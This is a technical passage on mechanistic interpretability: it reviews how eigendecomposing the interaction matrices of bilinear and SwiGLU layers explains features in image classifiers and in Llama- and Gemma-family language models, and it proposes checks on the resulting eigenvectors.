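At (3, 3), the first square contributes all of the 4.5. At (3, 0), the two squares contribute 1.125 and −1.125, which cancel, as they should when one input is zero. The neuron multiplies its two inputs, but each eigenvector combines them with weights of equal size, so an analyst who looked at only one eigenvector would miss the multiplication.

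Any single neuron has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. If θ is the angle between its gate and up rows, they are

¼cₙ‖w_g‖‖w_u‖(cos θ + 1) and ¼cₙ‖w_g‖‖w_u‖(cos θ − 1)

Perpendicular rows give equal and opposite eigenvalues, as in the example. Rows that point in the same direction give only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the neuron's approximation is a single square. A whole layer sums the contributions of thousands of neurons, and the eigenvectors of the sum need not resemble those of any one neuron.

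### Choosing an output direction

The unembedding vector of a class or token is a natural choice for u in a shallow model. It also works in the last layer of a deep model, once the analyst has folded in the scales of the final normalisation. In earlier layers, it captures only the layer's direct effect on the token's score, not its effect through later layers.

For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues take output directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs. Its encoder has one vector per feature, and a feature becomes active when the layer's output points far enough along that vector. Using this vector as u shows which inputs activate the feature. In this case u is learned from data, but the eigenvectors for a given u are still computed from the weights alone.

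A third source of output directions is a later layer's eigenvectors. *Weight-based Decomposition* decomposes a two-layer image classifier by using each second-layer eigenvector as an output direction for the first layer. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, and at Llama's width, two steps would already produce almost 17 million. The method also does not account for the attention between layers.

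If no output direction is available, a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) can supply some. Pearce and colleagues flatten the bilinear tensor into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of inputs, and compute its singular value decomposition. Each singular value comes with an output direction and an interaction matrix. They then decompose the interaction matrix into eigenvectors.

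For Llama 2 7B, the flattened matrix would have 69 billion entries, but there is no need to build it. The output directions are the eigenvectors of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W_dNW_dᵀ, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the flattened matrix.

On MNIST, the leading HOSVD direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The next direction separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much more interpretable than the ones for individual digits, but they expect HOSVD to be more useful when there are many output classes.

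### Gemma's second normalisation

Like Gemma 4, Gemma 2 applies a second RMSNorm to the layer's output. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a median relative error of 0.94 when treating the raw outputs of Gemma's attention and feed-forward modules as their contributions to the residual stream, and 8 × 10⁻⁸ when reading the contributions after the second RMSNorm.

If γ′ holds the learned scales of this second step and r is the root mean square of the raw output f(x), the contribution along a stream direction u is

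(γ′ ⊙ u)ᵀf(x)/r

The procedure should therefore use γ′ ⊙ u as the output direction. At any one input, r is the same positive number for every eigenvector, so it does not affect the signs or relative sizes of their contributions. But r varies between inputs, so an analyst has to divide by it before comparing an eigenvector's contributions to different tokens.

The normalisation step is easy to misidentify in the code because Gemma 2 applies `post_attention_layernorm` to the output of attention, whereas Llama and Qwen use the same name for the step before the feed-forward layer.

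### Results on images

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep the accuracy loss below 1%.

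The top eigenvectors were also fairly stable, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between separately trained models of the same size. Models trained without added input noise had less clear eigenvectors, which put large weights on pixels near the edges of the image, a sign of overfitting. Developers do not normally train language models with such noise, so the eigenvectors of a pretrained model could be harder to interpret.

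Two further experiments tested whether the eigenvectors describe what the classifier does. The first used a task from a public interpretability challenge, whose hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the hidden image. This task favours the method because the rule, like a squared dot product, gives the same result for a pattern and its opposite.

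In the second experiment, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors for one digit to construct a pattern that would make the model classify other images as that digit. They first had to correct for overlap, because eigenvectors for different digits are not perpendicular and a pattern along one can activate several. Adding the pattern lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and shifted the errors towards the intended digit.

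Individual eigenvectors can still be misleading. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s.

### Results on language

Pearce and colleagues' main language example comes from a six-layer, 33-million-parameter bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories. One output feature, which they call "not-good", activates when a negation such as "not" coincides with input features that promote negative words. It then promotes positive words. Neither kind of input activates the feature by itself.

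The interaction matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. If a and b are the input's components along the two eigenvectors, their joint contribution is

0.62a² − 0.66b² ≈ 0.64(a + b)(a − b)

This is roughly a product of two linear functions, the same structure as in the two-input neuron. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When the negation is added, the terms no longer cancel, and the output is large and positive.

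The sum of these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The first figure means the sum accounts for 44% of the variance, so much of the feature's behaviour depends on the other 510 eigenvectors or on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example by hand.

In a broader survey, Pearce and colleagues studied many features in three bilinear models, with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. In a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, a single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. They computed these correlations only on inputs where the feature was active, because they regarded the activity of inactive features as mostly noise.

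The results depend strongly on how long the autoencoder has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated every feature with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
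| Share of the model's loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The layer's weights were the same throughout, so the rise in correlation came entirely from better output directions. The usual measures of autoencoder quality barely changed. If features in a Llama layer appear to need hundreds of eigenvectors, the cause could be an undertrained autoencoder, which those measures would probably not reveal.

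### A layer trained with a gate function

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, applied the procedure to layers that do have a gate function. Their gate, SQS, is

σ(z) = (z − 0.01·sgn(z))/(1 + 0.5|z|)

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. It is far from linear over a wide range, with values of 0.66 at z = 1 and 1.67 at z = 10, and it never exceeds 2. Abohwo and Mosen trained one-layer classifiers with this gate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing. They then computed eigenvectors from the weights as if the gate were absent.

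The leading eigenvectors again resembled digits and garments. Their cosine similarity with the eigenvectors of ordinary bilinear models, averaged over five runs, was 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5. The 0.95 is higher than the 0.8 to 0.9 that Pearce and colleagues found between separately trained bilinear models, perhaps because Abohwo and Mosen trained with different amounts of noise.

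The study shows that a gate function need not ruin the eigenvectors, but it provides little evidence about SwiGLU. SQS changes sign with z, so a bias-free layer with this gate gives the same output at x and −x, as a quadratic form does. With SiLU, the layer's output also has a part that changes sign with x. Similarity to a bilinear model's eigenvectors is also indirect evidence, because it does not measure how well the eigenvectors predict the gated layer's output. Abohwo and Mosen also trained language models with SQS, but only compared their losses.

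### Eigenvectors of Llama weights

Sun and colleagues appear to have published the only eigendecomposition of interaction matrices from a released Llama model. They studied massive activations in Llama 2 7B and computed an interaction matrix for each coordinate of the residual stream. Because SiLU barely changes the gate pre-activations of the tokens with these activations, they replaced SiLU(z) with z instead of z/2.

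Coordinates with massive activations had by far the largest interaction matrices, but only in the layers that create or cancel the massive values. For these coordinates, one eigenvalue was orders of magnitude larger than the others. The leading eigenvector was nearly the same for every affected coordinate, which explains why the coordinates always become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

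This happens because a few neurons have unusually large output weights for these coordinates, and their gate and up rows are nearly collinear. The single-neuron formula gives only one large eigenvalue when the rows are nearly collinear.

With x normalised to length √d, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ contributes λ·d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the eigenvector and x. This contribution averages λ over inputs in random directions and is 4,096λ for a perfectly aligned input. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the tokens in the vocabulary become massive when they come first in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies a fixed linear map to it, which turns it towards the leading eigenvector.

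In this case, eigenvectors computed from pretrained SwiGLU weights explain a real behaviour of the model. But the case is unusually easy because the gates of the affected tokens are open and one direction dominates. Most tokens have almost no component along that direction, and the other coordinates that Sun and colleagues examined have no dominant eigenvalue. However, single coordinates rarely correspond to meaningful features, so better-chosen output directions could still have a few dominant eigenvectors.

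Mukhopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 1.28-billion-parameter model with Llama's architecture, which they trained on 5 billion tokens. For coordinates with massive activations, the largest eigenvalue was typically 0.39 times the matrix's norm ‖Q‖, compared with about 0.044 for a random symmetric matrix of the same size. The leading eigenvector still accounts for only about 15% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, so even these matrices don't have a single dominant direction.

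The results also conflict with Sun and colleagues' claim that the affected coordinates share a special direction. The leading eigenvectors of different massive coordinates had a typical absolute cosine of 0.53, barely more than the 0.46 for ordinary coordinates. Averaging may partly explain the disagreement, since the 0.53 figure covers all 16 layers, while Sun and colleagues focused on the layers that produce and cancel the massive values.

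Both cosines are far above the 0.018 expected for random directions. An eigenvector may therefore rank first for one output direction only because it ranks near the top for most of the others, in which case we learn little from it about that output.

No comparable study appears to exist for Gemma. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* decomposes matrices from Gemma 3, but each matrix applies only to a single prompt.

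### Opposite inputs

The even-part identity, like guydar's related result, guarantees only that a SwiGLU layer's response to one of two opposite inputs is at least half as strong as the bilinear response. An eigenvector does not show which of the two inputs gets the stronger response.

The massive activations in Llama 2 7B illustrate this. The neurons that produce them have nearly collinear gate and up rows, so their gates are open for one sign of the leading eigenvector and shut for the other. An equally strong input in the opposite direction would produce almost no output, but the quadratic form would predict another massive activation.

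An eigenvector can also have different meanings on its positive and negative sides. *Weight-based Decomposition* found one for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched 1s with different slants. A SwiGLU layer might respond strongly to only one side. Before interpreting an eigenvector, an analyst should therefore record v·x on real text and examine the examples with positive and negative values separately. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the missing sign matters less, although the size of the response can still be wrong.

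### Large eigenvalues and frequent inputs

An eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer would respond to a direction, not how often real inputs contain it. If C is the average of xxᵀ over real inputs, eigenvector vᵢ contributes λᵢ·vᵢᵀCvᵢ on average. Ranking eigenvectors by this quantity can give a different order than ranking them by eigenvalue.

In the two-input neuron, the eigenvalues ¼ and −¼ have equal magnitude, but the average contributions of their eigenvectors also depend on the inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The mean square of the input is then 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so the average contributions are 0.45 and −0.05. The first is nine times the second in magnitude.

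A more thorough correction is to diagonalise C^½(½Q)C^½ instead of ½Q. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the resulting components vary independently, and each component with eigenvalue μ contributes 2μ² to the variance of the approximation's output. The corresponding input directions are generally not perpendicular in the original coordinates, and the analysis now depends on C as well as the weights.

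The choice of ranking made little difference on MNIST, where *Weight-based Decomposition* found that the eigenvector with the highest average activation often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. The choice may matter more in language models. In the four Llama- and Qwen-style models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained, coordinates with massive activations tended to be larger than average in the normalised input, but the gate and up projections put less weight on them than on almost any other coordinates. Ranking by eigenvalue would therefore tend to understate these coordinates. Weighting by C may overstate them because a few extreme tokens can dominate the average, so C is worth computing both with and without those tokens.

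The least-squares quadratics in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* can be eigendecomposed in the same way, so an analyst could also use one of them to give less weight to neurons whose gates rarely open.

### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but the features of a language model probably are not, since there seem to be more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer's output along u is (p·x)² + (q·x)², where p and q are unit vectors 60° apart. The eigenvectors lie along p + q and p − q, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so neither is a feature that the layer uses. The first has a cosine of 0.87 with both features and blends them, while the second measures the difference between them.

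If p and q were exactly perpendicular, the two eigenvalues would be equal, and any rotation of p and q within their plane would be an equally valid pair of eigenvectors. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost the same problem, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate the eigenvectors far. An analyst should then interpret the plane they span rather than each vector separately. The opposite error also occurs when a single product appears as two eigenvectors, as in the two-input neuron and the "not-good" feature.

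Pearce and colleagues expect these problems to be worst when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest looking for sparse, possibly overlapping components of the bilinear tensor instead.

### Checking the eigenvectors of an approximated layer

A first check is to compare the eigenvalues with those of a random matrix. For a large symmetric matrix with independent random entries, the largest eigenvalue is about 2/√d times the norm ‖Q‖, which is 0.031‖Q‖ at Llama's width of 4,096. Pearce and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the "not-good" feature.

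Trained weights can exceed this baseline for reasons unrelated to u, such as a few neurons whose weight rows have very large norms. A stricter baseline keeps the layer's real gate and up projections but shuffles the numbers cₙ among the neurons. If the shuffled matrices have equally dominant eigenvalues, or the same leading eigenvectors, the structure comes from the layer in general rather than from u.

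The next step is to test whether the eigenvectors predict what the original layer does. This requires running the model on text and comparing three quantities for each token: the sum over the leading eigenvectors, the full approximation ½xᵀQx, and the true output uᵀf(x). The first two differ by the error from dropping eigenvectors, and the last two differ by the error from removing the gate. For a single SwiGLU neuron whose gate and up values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, no quadratic form can have a correlation above 0.84 with the true output, even with all its eigenvectors. For a GeGLU neuron, the limit is 0.77.

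This comparison has to include inputs on which the feature is inactive. Pearce and colleagues left these out, which did not harm their main purpose because their models had no gate. In a SwiGLU layer, the approximation typically errs by predicting a large output where closed gates keep the actual output close to zero. A correlation computed only on active inputs would miss many of these cases.

Interventions on the original model would give the strongest evidence. One simple test is to reverse the sign of v·x at the layer's normalised input and leave all other components unchanged. The input keeps its length, and the quadratic form predicts no change in the output along u, because eigenvectors do not interact and the square of v·x stays the same. Since the even part is exactly this quadratic form, any change must come from the odd part and measures how much the approximation misses along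 that eigenvector.

Varying v·x gradually shows the shape of the response in more detail. The approximation predicts a parabola centred on zero, while a neuron-like gated response would be steep on one side and almost flat on the other. The values of v·x should stay within the range found on real text, and varying the input along random directions with a similar spread can serve as a control.

An eigenvector's effect on the model's final predictions has to be measured separately. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 easily interpreted directions downstream of the neurons carrying the true-or-false verdict. Of these, 52 opposed the signal from those neurons, 16 reinforced it, and 13 had no reliable connection with it. Later layers might likewise cancel an eigenvector's effect on the layer's output, even if the eigenvector has a clear meaning.

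Ahmad and colleagues replaced a direction's value with its value on a matched prompt that has the opposite answer, to avoid unnatural activations. The same method would work for v·x, where v is an eigenvector. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the eigenvectors of ordinary features in a released Llama or Gemma model.
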